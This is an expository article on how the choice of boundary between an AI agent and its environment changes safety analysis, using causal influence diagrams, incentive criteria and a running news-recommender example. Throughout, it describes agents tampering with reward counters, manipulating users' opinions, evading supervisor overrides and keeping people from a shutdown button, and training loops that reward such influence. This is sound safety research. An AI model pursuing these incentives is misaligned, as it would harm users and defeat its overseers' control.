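# How the modelling boundary around an AI agent changes conclusions about its safety

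## What the boundary around an agent is, and four ways to draw it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information and selects actions in response. Everything it interacts with is its environment. The modelling boundary is the line between the two in a formal model of an AI system. Nothing in the hardware marks this line, so whoever builds the model has to choose where it goes. To assess whether a system might manipulate its users or rewrite the program that scores it, a researcher first draws the boundary and then reasons about what lies on either side. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) warns that researchers often assume a model of the agent and its environment with little justification, and that mistakes in the model carry over into the safety analysis.

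Most of these models share a few terms. Observations are the signals the agent receives, and actions are the signals it sends out. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into actions. A reward is a number that scores how well things are going. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error, the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

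Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give a minimal formal version. They call a pair of finite sets, the possible actions and the possible observations, an interface. A history is a sequence of past actions and observations. An agent is any function that takes a history ending in an observation and returns probabilities for the next action, and an environment is any function that takes a history ending in an action and returns probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses nearly the same definitions and treats an agent and its policy as the same thing. Neither function includes a body, a memory chip or a goal, so anyone applying the definitions to a real machine has to decide which parts belong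 to the agent and which to the environment.

An imaginary news assistant picks articles for a reader. A program counts the reader's clicks and turns them into a score, engineers retrain the assistant every week, and a supervisor can override a pick by replacing the article with a different one. People could disagree about whether almost any of these parts belongs inside the agent's boundary: the trained policy, the weekly training procedure, the click counter, the supervisor, even the reader's opinions.

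### The convention in reinforcement learning

The usual convention in reinforcement learning puts most of these parts outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), states that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. The boundary therefore usually runs inside a robot's body. Motors, linkages and sensors count as environment, because a controller can send a voltage to a motor but cannot directly set where the arm ends up. Something can be part of the environment even if the agent fully understands it, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. The boundary also depends on the modeller's purpose. A driver's actions could be defined as movements of the steering wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or choices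 of destination, and the chapter leaves as an exercise whether any one of these levels is the right one.

Reward also goes outside the agent, even when the machine computes it internally. Sutton and Barto reason that the reward computation defines the task, and so must lie beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. This is a stipulation about the problem, not a description of hardware. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that even a board game score has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with a broad enough range of actions could in principle tamper with it. The convention thus has an awkward consequence for the news assistant. Placing the click counter in the environment means that the assistant can't simply set its value, but actions affect the environment, so the assistant may still be able to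 change the counter by acting on it.

### As a decision process

The model that goes with this convention is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is to find a policy π that maximises the expected discounted sum

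J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …].

The next state can depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still affects the future.

For the news assistant, the state might be the reader's interests and recent reading, the action the choice of an article, and the reward a click. But the assistant can't observe the reader's interests directly. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) accounts for this by treating the state as hidden and giving the agent only signals about it, such as past clicks.

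In an MDP, the agent is only the policy. The reader becomes part of the transition function, and the click counter becomes part of the reward function R. The supervisor fits badly, because the environment in an MDP executes whatever action the policy selects. To study overrides in general, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds a function that gives the probability of each executed action given the policy and the state. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which these probabilities are the policy's own. The weekly retraining is also missing, because an MDP ranks policies and has no variable for the procedure that produces them.

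A plain MDP also cannot represent a difference between what the click counter rewards and what its designers meant, because its single reward function, R, defines the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates the intended reward function from the implemented one, which is typically a program on a nearby computer that the agent's actions may alter from one step to the next. An analyst could instead include the program's contents in the state and still have an MDP, but rewriting the counter to report endless clicks would then count as success.

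### As an influence diagram

An influence diagram is a causal graph that splits the state into separate variables. It has decision nodes, utility nodes for what the agent optimises, and chance nodes for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows into decision nodes show what information the agent has when it decides. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) redraws MDPs, POMDPs and a range of proposals for safe AI in this notation.

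In the assistant's diagram, one arrow runs from the chosen article to the reader's opinions, another from those opinions to clicks, and a third directly from the article to clicks. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse a content recommender with almost exactly this structure, and *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) applies the same method to media recommendation. Because the reader's opinions have their own node, the analyst can ask whether the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on them, meaning that it can raise its own utility by influencing them. The MDP contains the same causal facts, but they are implicit in the transition function.

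The agent is now the rule at the decision node, and the modeller can choose whether to give the click counter, the override and next week's version of the assistant their own nodes. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the modeller can merge or split variables. For example, an MDP with a modifiable reward function is an MDP whose state appears as two nodes instead of one. They also concede that the utility node is "a kind of fiction" for a system whose parameters are frozen after training, as the assistant's are between retrainings. It receives no reward then, but it still acts as if it were optimising the reward it had in training.

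The graph alone cannot show how strong an incentive is, and it represents causal relationships that change over time poorly. For example, it is hard to draw a system that starts out goal-directed and becomes less so through damage or changes it makes to itself.

### As a game

A game has several decision-makers, each with its own decisions and utility. Kenton and colleagues draw it as an influence diagram in which colours show which player each decision or utility node belongs to. To turn the assistant's diagram into a game, the modeller changes the supervisor from a chance node to a player.

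Modelling the supervisor as a player rather than a chance node matters because a player can adapt, while a chance node follows a fixed rule. Suppose the engineers alter the assistant so that it picks more sensational stories. A supervisor modelled as a chance node still responds to each article exactly as before, but one modelled as a player may adopt a stricter policy, and the assistant's best policy then depends on the supervisor's. The analyst can no longer predict the outcome by maximising a single quantity, and needs a solution concept such as Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

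Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a game of this type between a human and an AI agent. Both act in the same environment and maximise the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward is, so the agent has to infer it from what the human does. If we draw the boundary this way, the model of the news assistant has no click counter. The task is defined by a parameter that only the human knows, rather than by a program in the environment, so the question of whether the agent would tamper with that program no longer applies.

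But modelling the interaction as a game requires assuming that the human has a definite utility and pursues it competently. This fits poorly if the supervisor is tired or easily persuaded. It also fits poorly if the assistant influences the supervisor's preferences, because the diagram of the cooperative game represents the human's preferences as a single fixed parameter. Kenton and colleagues remark that humans can be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others", but the modeller of a game has to decide in advance which description to use.

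### As part of its own world

In the models above, a policy acts on the world through set channels, and the world affects the policy only through the policy's observations. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents dualistic and explains the term with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can alter herself, and her surroundings can alter or break her. Agents like Emmy are called embedded. They lack well-defined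 input and output channels and may have to reason about themselves. Theory is much more developed for agents like Alexei, whose formal counterpart is AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable.

When modelled as an embedded agent, the news assistant is a file of numbers on a server, and the click counter runs on the next machine. Engineers overwrite the file every week, using data that the assistant's own choices helped to produce. The modeller chooses which part of this larger system to call the agent, and treats the retraining, the override and the rewritten counter as ordinary events within the system.

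Choice becomes hard to express. Alexei can compare actions by feeding each into the function. Emmy will take one action, which is a fact about her world, and Demski and Garrabrant say it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the others.

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, make it possible to state the difficulty more exactly. They build three models from the same histories of actions and observations. An environment model predicts observations given any actions, and an agent model predicts actions given any observations. A joint model predicts both together and takes no input. It describes the coupled system as it runs, so one cannot supply a different action to see what would follow.

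Their worked example has a hidden bit. One action re-tosses it like a fair coin, another holds it fixed, and each step gives a noisy reading of it. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because longer runs of holding keep producing new degrees of confidence about the bit. If a simple controller chooses the actions, holding once or twice and then re-tossing, a joint model needs only finitely many states. The joint model is smaller because it leaves out what would happen under sequences the controller never produces, but those may be the sequences a safety analysis needs to examine.

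Formal theories of embedded agents exist. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent step by step. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that holds beliefs about whole "universes" that contain it, and predicts its own actions along with its observations.

### A boundary in the analysis and a boundary in the design

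The analyst chooses where to draw the boundary, and moving it changes the analyst's conclusions but not the system. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) illustrates this with programs that learn to play Atari games. These programs commonly shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it, and an analyst can count the shrinking as part of the agent or the environment. Many learning algorithms run identically either way, but the theory about them differs. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations and one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in the other. The learner can only estimate 0.5 for both, and its average reward is 0.5 however the analyst describes the situations. A standard bound guarantees an expected reward of at least −0.5 if the analyst treats them as two states, and at least 0.5 if the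 analyst merges them into one state with a random reward.

A boundary in the design is part of the system's objective, learning rule or world model, so moving it changes the system's behaviour. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained user model, instead of for actual clicks. Training then gives the system no reason to shift the user's opinions, because doing so no longer raises its score. This works only if the model predicts the clicks of the original user, unaffected by earlier recommendations. Kenton and colleagues show how easily engineers could break this condition. If they fit the click model to past user data, as is common, users' reactions to recommendations feed back into the objective, and the policy adapts to them again. Even a sound boundary of this type may not keep users' preferences stable.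 In a simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), removing the incentive to influence users reduced the change in their preferences but did not stop it, and preferences drifted faster the more often users saw the same topic.

The two boundaries can differ. Langlois and Everitt use influence diagrams for the causal structure that a learning algorithm optimises, and note that it may differ from the structure that generates the data. For example, a supervisor might override the news assistant every day while its learning rule computes values as though every chosen article had gone out. An analyst who included the overrides in the diagram would then predict that the assistant will try to evade the supervisor, even though training does nothing to encourage this. Under a different learning rule, training does encourage evasion, and an analyst who left the overrides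 out would fail to predict it.

A statement such as "the assistant has no incentive to alter its click counter" may hold in a model only because the model contains no counter that could change. Evaluating any conclusion about manipulation, self-modification or oversight therefore means checking whether it still holds when the boundary moves and, if it doesn't, whether the move changed the machine or only its description.

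## How incentives are read off an influence diagram

An analyst can use an influence diagram to ask, before anyone has trained a system, which parts of the world the system could gain by changing. Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it optimises, and chance nodes for everything else. The arrows form no cycles, and none lead out of a utility node. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent knows when it decides.

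An arrow in an influence diagram permits one variable to depend on another without fixing how or how much, so many sets of functions fit the same graph. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give each chance and utility node a function that computes its value from random noise and the nodes that point to it. The decision node has no function until the agent selects a policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected total utility.

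These criteria apply to diagrams with a single decision. An analyst can still apply them to an MDP by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but the analysis then can't show which step of the policy an incentive belongs to.

### Incentives to control

Under an older test, an agent would want to control a variable if it would gain from being able to set that variable at will. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) argues that this test overstates what drives an agent. By this test, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so. An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent's decision can affect the variable.

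To define it, let X(d) be the value that variable X would take if the agent made decision d. Let U(X(d)) be the total utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision continued to affect everything else in the usual way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation o that the agent may observe and some alternative decision d for which

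E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if changing only the first copy would change the agent's expected utility.

Suppose a sensational article agitates the reader and a sober one does not. An agitated reader clicks with probability 0.6 and a calm one with probability 0.4, whichever article is on the screen. The assistant's best policy is to show the sensational article, for an expected 0.6 clicks. If the reader saw that article but had the state of mind that the sober one would have produced, expected clicks would fall to 0.4, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's state of mind.

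Checking a diagram for this incentive does not require numbers. The graphical criterion is that a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, must run from the decision through X to a utility node. In the content recommender that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the user's opinions after seeing the posts lie on such a path. The user's original opinions affect clicks, so the system would gain from setting them, but no directed path leads to them from the decision.

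A harmful effect can fall outside this definition. If the assistant's articles made readers miserable without affecting their clicks, the assistant would have no instrumental control incentive on their misery, even if every optimal policy caused it. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) adds the broader concept of an impact incentive, which covers side effects as well as effects that help the agent gain utility.

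### What a path proves

Everitt and colleagues prove that their criterion is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the graph has no path from the decision through X to utility, then no set of functions that fits the graph produces an instrumental control incentive on X. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect utility. In both cases U(X(d)) equals U, so the two expectations in the definition are equal.

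Completeness means only that, if the path exists, at least one set of functions that fits the graph produces the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing such a set. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1. If X took the value that a decision of 0 would give it, utility would fall from 1 to 0, so there is an incentive on X.

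The real system may have quite different functions. For example, the assistant might have to show either a left-wing or a right-wing article, each of which moves the reader's opinions towards its own side. Readers at either extreme click with probability 0.5, and readers in the middle with probability 0.3. The article affects opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the diagram contains a path from the article to clicks through opinions. But expected clicks stay at 0.5 if the opinions that one article produces are replaced with those that the other produces, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on the reader's opinions.

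A path therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but whether a given system has it depends on the functions relating its variables. Carey describes the criteria as a way to rule incentives out. They are complete because they rule out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone. Even when an incentive is present, it describes only optimal policies, so to predict behaviour from it, Carey and colleagues assume that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals.

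Ruling an incentive out also depends on having the right arrows. Suppose an analyst draws arrows from the article to the reader's opinions and from the article to clicks, but leaves out the arrow from opinions to clicks. If the article completely determines the reader's opinions, this diagram can give every outcome the same probability as the true diagram under every policy. But it has no path through opinions to clicks, so the criterion rules out an incentive that the assistant may well have. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* gives an abstract example of this error. More records of articles, opinions and clicks would not expose the mistake. The analyst would have to change readers' opinions without changing the article and see whether clicks changed.

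### Incentives to respond

A different question for oversight is whether the agent's decision will change when something else does. A policy responds to a variable if setting that variable to a different value would change the decision in some circumstances. Everitt and colleagues define a variable as having a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

To apply the graphical criterion, the analyst first deletes every useless information link. A link is useless if, given the agent's decision and its other observations, the observation it supplies carries no further information about any utility the decision can affect. A response incentive on a variable is possible if and only if a directed path still leads from that variable to the decision.

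In one example, a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades and scores it on accuracy. The program receives each applicant's gender and high school. The example assumes that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects grades, and that gender affects neither. Gender therefore doesn't help predict grades, so the analyst deletes the link from gender to the prediction. The link from high school stays, which leaves a path from race through high school to the prediction. The program may therefore have an incentive to respond to race, even though race is not one of its inputs. It has no incentive to respond to gender. If the university withholds the name of the school, the path from race disappears, and so does the possible incentive.

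In that case a response incentive is a warning sign, but designers would want one on a shutdown button. It is a low standard, however, because an agent that sped up whenever someone pressed the button would also meet it. The graphical criterion gives a yes or no answer and doesn't distinguish obedience from any other reaction.

### Finding the agent by experiment

Both criteria assume that the analyst has marked the right node as the decision. Kenton and colleagues propose a way to test this assumption. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

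The definition depends on what a system would do in other conditions. An earlier proposal calls a system an agent if knowing its objective makes its behaviour much easier to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that this test depends only on what the system actually does, and so may count the rock as an agent. The test also fails in very simple settings, because the description of a choice between two actions is already too short to compress.

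A mechanised causal graph represents adaptation by adding a second node, called a mechanism, for each variable in the ordinary graph. The mechanism represents the rule that sets the variable. For a chance variable, this rule specifies how its probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. For a decision, it is the agent's policy. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that the second adapts to the first. An experimenter finds these arrows by changing one mechanism and checking whether another changes, while holding all other variables and mechanisms fixed.

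In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. In the ordinary graph, an arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to its utility.

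If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by moving as intended when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the probability is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30.

The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.40 here. It is positive when p and q are both above one half or both below it, and negative when one is above and the other below. If either is exactly one half, the choice makes no difference.

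| Moves as intended (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

If an experimenter lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1 and gives the mouse time to learn this, a mouse that seeks cheese switches from right to left. This reveals an arrow from the rule for the cheese to the mouse's policy. Lowering p below one half while keeping q at 0.9 reveals another arrow, from the rule for slipping to the policy. The change has to be large enough to change which direction is best. With q at 0.6, the mouse still does best by going right, so an experimenter who stopped there might conclude that it doesn't adapt.

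These arrows alone don't show what the mouse is after, since its policy adapts to the slipping as well as to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the goal from the means by cutting variables off from their effects. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of its position, and the mouse learns this, it no longer has a reason to adapt to how slippery the floor is, which shows that its position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph to cut off, so the policy still depends on the rule for the cheese, and the experimenter marks getting the cheese as the utility. The choice between left and right counts as a decision because the mouse's policy adapts for the sake of the choice's consequences, and would stop adapting if the choice had no effect on the mouse's position.

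The procedure can find a decision only if the graph includes the goal or some means to it, and if the agent can learn about the experimenter's changes. It can also mislabel other nodes as decisions. To guarantee a correct graph, Kenton and colleagues need stronger assumptions, including that agents choose optimally in every situation and break ties the same way each time. The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes, so the same thermometer can be labelled a decision in one graph and a utility in another.

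A purely behavioural definition can also be too broad. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that any variable behaves optimally for a utility that never changes, because every choice is then equally good. This description makes no false predictions, but it is uninformative. They therefore reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for variables whose own rule differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock fails this test, but the mouse passes because its rule is "go right" when q is 0.9 and "go left" when q is 0.1.

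### Changes before and after the policy is chosen

The mouse switches sides only if it can learn that the cheese has moved. More generally, *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions made before the agents choose their policies from those made afterwards. In a mechanised graph, an earlier intervention acts on a mechanism, so its effects can spread to the policies, whereas a later one acts on an ordinary variable and leaves the policies unchanged.

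For the mouse, a change beforehand means moving the cheese in every trial while the mouse is still learning. With q at 0.1, the mouse learns to go left and succeeds with probability 0.70. A change afterwards means moving the cheese in a single trial, once the mouse has settled on going right. It still goes right, and succeeds with probability 0.30. The results differ, even though the physical change in that trial is the same, because the mouse's policy could adapt only in the first case.

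Response incentives show whether a policy, once fixed, would react to a later change, such as someone pressing a shutdown button. Even if the policy reliably stops when someone presses the button, training may have rewarded it for keeping people away from the button. To find out whether training has this effect, engineers would have to change how the button works, retrain the system and compare the policies. They can't find this out by testing the finished system, because its policy no longer adapts.

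With several agents, a change may come before one agent settles on its policy but after another has done so. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases in which each agent knows about only some of the changes. For example, engineers might alter the click counter and tell the news assistant's supervisor before they retrain the assistant. The supervisor could then adapt at once, while the assistant's policy stayed the same. A game can also have several equilibria, so a change may have no single effect. The analyst then has to check whether a conclusion holds in all of them.

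### The assumption behind the criteria

Graphical incentive analysis assumes that the rules governing non-decision variables do not adapt to other rules. The mouse example satisfies this assumption. The mouse's policy adapts to the ice and the cheese, but the ice doesn't become more slippery because someone moved the cheese, and the cheese doesn't move because the mouse changed its policy. As a result, arrows between mechanisms in the mechanised graph lead only into the mouse's policy.

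Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the graphical criteria only when non-decision mechanisms have no incoming arrows. The criteria trace influence along the arrows of the ordinary graph and treat the functions behind those arrows as given. If one of these functions changes in response to another, influence can travel by a route that the ordinary graph doesn't contain. This happens with the recommender that optimises predicted clicks when engineers fit its click model to past user data. The recommender's policy then adapts to how recommendations change opinions, although the ordinary graph has no path through those opinions to the predicted clicks.

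The assumption is a weak form of a common principle in causal modelling, that the mechanisms in a system are independent of one another. The standard example is that air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however mountainous the country is. The full principle fails wherever there is an agent, because an agent's policy adapts to other mechanisms. Graphical incentive analysis allows policies to adapt in this way and requires only that the other mechanisms do not.

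Single-decision analysis can fail for the same reason when there are other decision-makers. Everitt and colleagues note that an adversary who knows an agent has gained access to more information may act more cautiously, which may leave the agent worse off than it was without the information. A single-decision analysis holds the adversary's policy fixed, so extra information can never do harm. In actor-critic systems, which have two learning components, one component can act as though it had an instrumental control incentive that the single-decision criterion does not detect.

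The assumption that a chance node follows a fixed rule is most reliable for physical processes and simple programs, and least reliable for anything that people or algorithms adjust in response to the rest of the system. A counter that adds up the news assistant's clicks follows the same rule whatever the assistant's policy is, but a supervisor might become stricter when the assistant turns sensational. An analyst who draws that supervisor as a chance node can wrongly rule out an incentive even if every arrow in the diagram is correct.

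## Which part of a system counts as the agent

Graphical incentive analysis starts from a node that the modeller marks as the decision. Many AI systems contain several candidates for that node, such as components that learn from each other, a training process that produces a policy, or a team of models that share a task. Choosing a different candidate can reverse the conclusion about what the system has an incentive to influence.

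### One component or the whole system

Actor-critic methods, a common family in reinforcement learning, split a learner into two components. The critic estimates the reward that each action will bring, and the actor chooses actions using those estimates. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version with a single step. The critic produces Q, a list with one estimate for each action. The actor chooses an action A, and its utility is the critic's estimate for that action, Y = Q(A). The action affects the state S, which determines the reward R. The critic's utility is

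W = −(R − Y)²,

which is highest when the estimate matches the reward.

Suppose the news assistant works this way, with the reader's state of mind as the state and a click as a reward of 1. With the click probabilities from the earlier example, the critic learns an estimate of 0.6 for the sensational article and 0.4 for the sober one, and the actor learns to show the sensational article. Then readers grow tired of being agitated, and their click probability in that state falls to 0.3. If the engineers have frozen the critic, the actor keeps showing the sensational article because the critic's estimate for it is still 0.6. If they have frozen the actor instead, the critic's estimate drops to 0.3, but the actor still shows the same article. The assistant switches to the sober article only if both components keep learning.

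An analyst might see the actor as just carrying out the critic's advice and draw only the critic as an agent. The action then becomes a chance node with no arrow from Q, because the critic affects the action by shaping the actor's policy during learning, and an ordinary influence diagram doesn't show influence on a policy. The only path from the critic's decision to its utility is Q → Y → W. Neither S nor R lies on that path, so by the graphical criterion, the critic has no instrumental control incentive on the reader's state of mind or on clicks. This conclusion is wrong for a system that learns to agitate readers whenever agitation brings clicks. Kenton and colleagues credit the example to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who raised it in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

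Kenton and colleagues' discovery procedure marks both components as agents with different utilities. The critic's rule adapts to the way the state responds to actions, and the actor's rule adapts to the critic's. The single-decision criterion doesn't apply to this diagram, and they say a replacement would have to capture the two components' combined influence. But the analyst can leave out Q, Y and W and draw one agent that chooses A to obtain R. The path is then A → S → R, and the agent has an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward.

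All three diagrams describe the same software, so the boundary is the analyst's choice. The two-agent diagram and the coarser one-agent diagram are both accurate, but they differ in detail. The critic-only diagram is wrong because it draws the actor as a chance node even though the actor's rule adapts to the critic's, which breaks the assumption behind the graphical criteria. An analyst could detect this mistake without already knowing the right answer. Drawing the boundary around a single component is therefore safe only if the parts outside don't adapt to the part inside.

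The boundary can also be too wide. Kenton and colleagues try their procedure on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, where only the human knows the parameter θ that defines the utility shared with the robot. The human makes two decisions, the robot makes two after seeing what the human did, and all four affect the shared utility. The procedure finds the right arrows between the rules, but then assigns all four decisions to one agent, because it groups decisions by the utility they serve and this game has only one. The proof that the procedure works excludes such cases by assumption. As a possible repair, Kenton and colleagues suggest checking whether the rules for the decisions depend on one another in a circle, which would not happen within a single agent that remembers enough.

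This error removes the supervisor from the safety analysis. The merged diagram describes a single agent that knows θ at some moments and not at others. It has no separate supervisor whom the robot could mislead or obey, so an analyst can't use it to study manipulation or oversight.

The same procedure can also fail to identify an agent. In another example, a red agent's choice affects a blue agent's utility but not its own, while the blue agent's choice affects both utilities. Since no path leads from the red agent's choice to its own utility, the procedure labels that choice a chance node. Yet the red agent's policy can affect its own utility, because the blue agent adapts to it. Threats and promises also work through what the other side expects.

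### The trained policy or the process that trained it

Under the causal definition, an agent must adapt when its actions begin to have different effects. A thermostat that turns on a heater when a room gets cold fails this test, because it would still turn the heater on in the cold if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, though the thermostat alone is not. They conclude the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. A frozen policy doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change, but the training process would have produced a different policy if those effects had been different during training. They argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness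 from the process that created them.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post on agency for the Causal Incentives Working Group, treat adaptation as a matter of degree and speed. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. Frozen policies are harder to classify when they are language models, because these can learn from their prompts. A model with fixed weights can change its behaviour at once if the prompt describes a change in its situation. If nothing in its input reveals the change, it can adapt only through retraining. For these models, adaptation can therefore happen in the policy as well as in the training process.

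The choice between policy and process matters most when the process has an incentive that the learner inside it lacks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests to find such cases. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its audience better, or by changing its audience until clicks are easier to predict. Krueger et al. say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not come to act on it even with ample capacity and training.

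One test is a prediction problem with two random targets, both with a mean of zero. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other target's variance falls to zero at the next step. The exaggerated prediction raises the current expected squared error by more than 0.25, but lowers the next step's by the other target's whole variance. A learner that minimises only its current error has no reason to exaggerate.

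The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are as follows.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more at the current step, whatever the previous move was. But an agent that always defects receives −0.5 at every step, while one that always cooperates receives 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent is supposed to care only about the current reward and should defect. If it cooperated, that would mean it had acquired an incentive to influence its own future situation.

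Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the top 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed. They made exaggerated predictions in one test and cooperated in the other, although the loss and the rewards had not changed. Shorter intervals made failure more common because the outer loop selected more often.

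Part of the explanation is that the outer loop works over a longer period than the learner. A learner that cooperates by chance tends to be in a better situation later, so it scores well when the outer loop measures it, and the outer loop copies it. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

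Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, however, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. The other part is a correlation between an agent's present and past moves. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But an agent usually repeats its previous move. If it always did, cooperating would earn 0 and defecting −0.5, so cooperation would look better. This correlation can lead a learner to cooperate even without an outer loop. In three of five runs of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, the agent went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time, again with a discount factor of zero.

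Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves learners between copies of the environment at every step. A learner that gives up reward now for more later leaves that copy before the later reward arrives, and the next learner there receives it. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to its level without an outer loop, although with ten learners and one-step intervals, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

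Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing users a topic always raises their interest in it, and users who like what they see come back more often. The experiment used 20 learners, an interval of ten steps and 20 trials. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. Below about 60% accuracy, population-based training produced less change in users than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, and above that level it produced more. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

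Users in this simulation change under every training method, so the experiment shows only that an outer loop can add to the change, and it doesn't measure how large the effect is in real recommenders. But the two tests show that an analyst can't infer what a system will learn to influence from the inner learner's objective alone. Adding the outer loop counts as a design change because it alters behaviour, yet a diagram drawn around the inner learner would not show it. If the news assistant's engineers train several versions every week, run each for a few days and keep the one with the most clicks, they have built an outer loop by hand. That loop can favour versions that change readers, even if each version learns only from immediate clicks.

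### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

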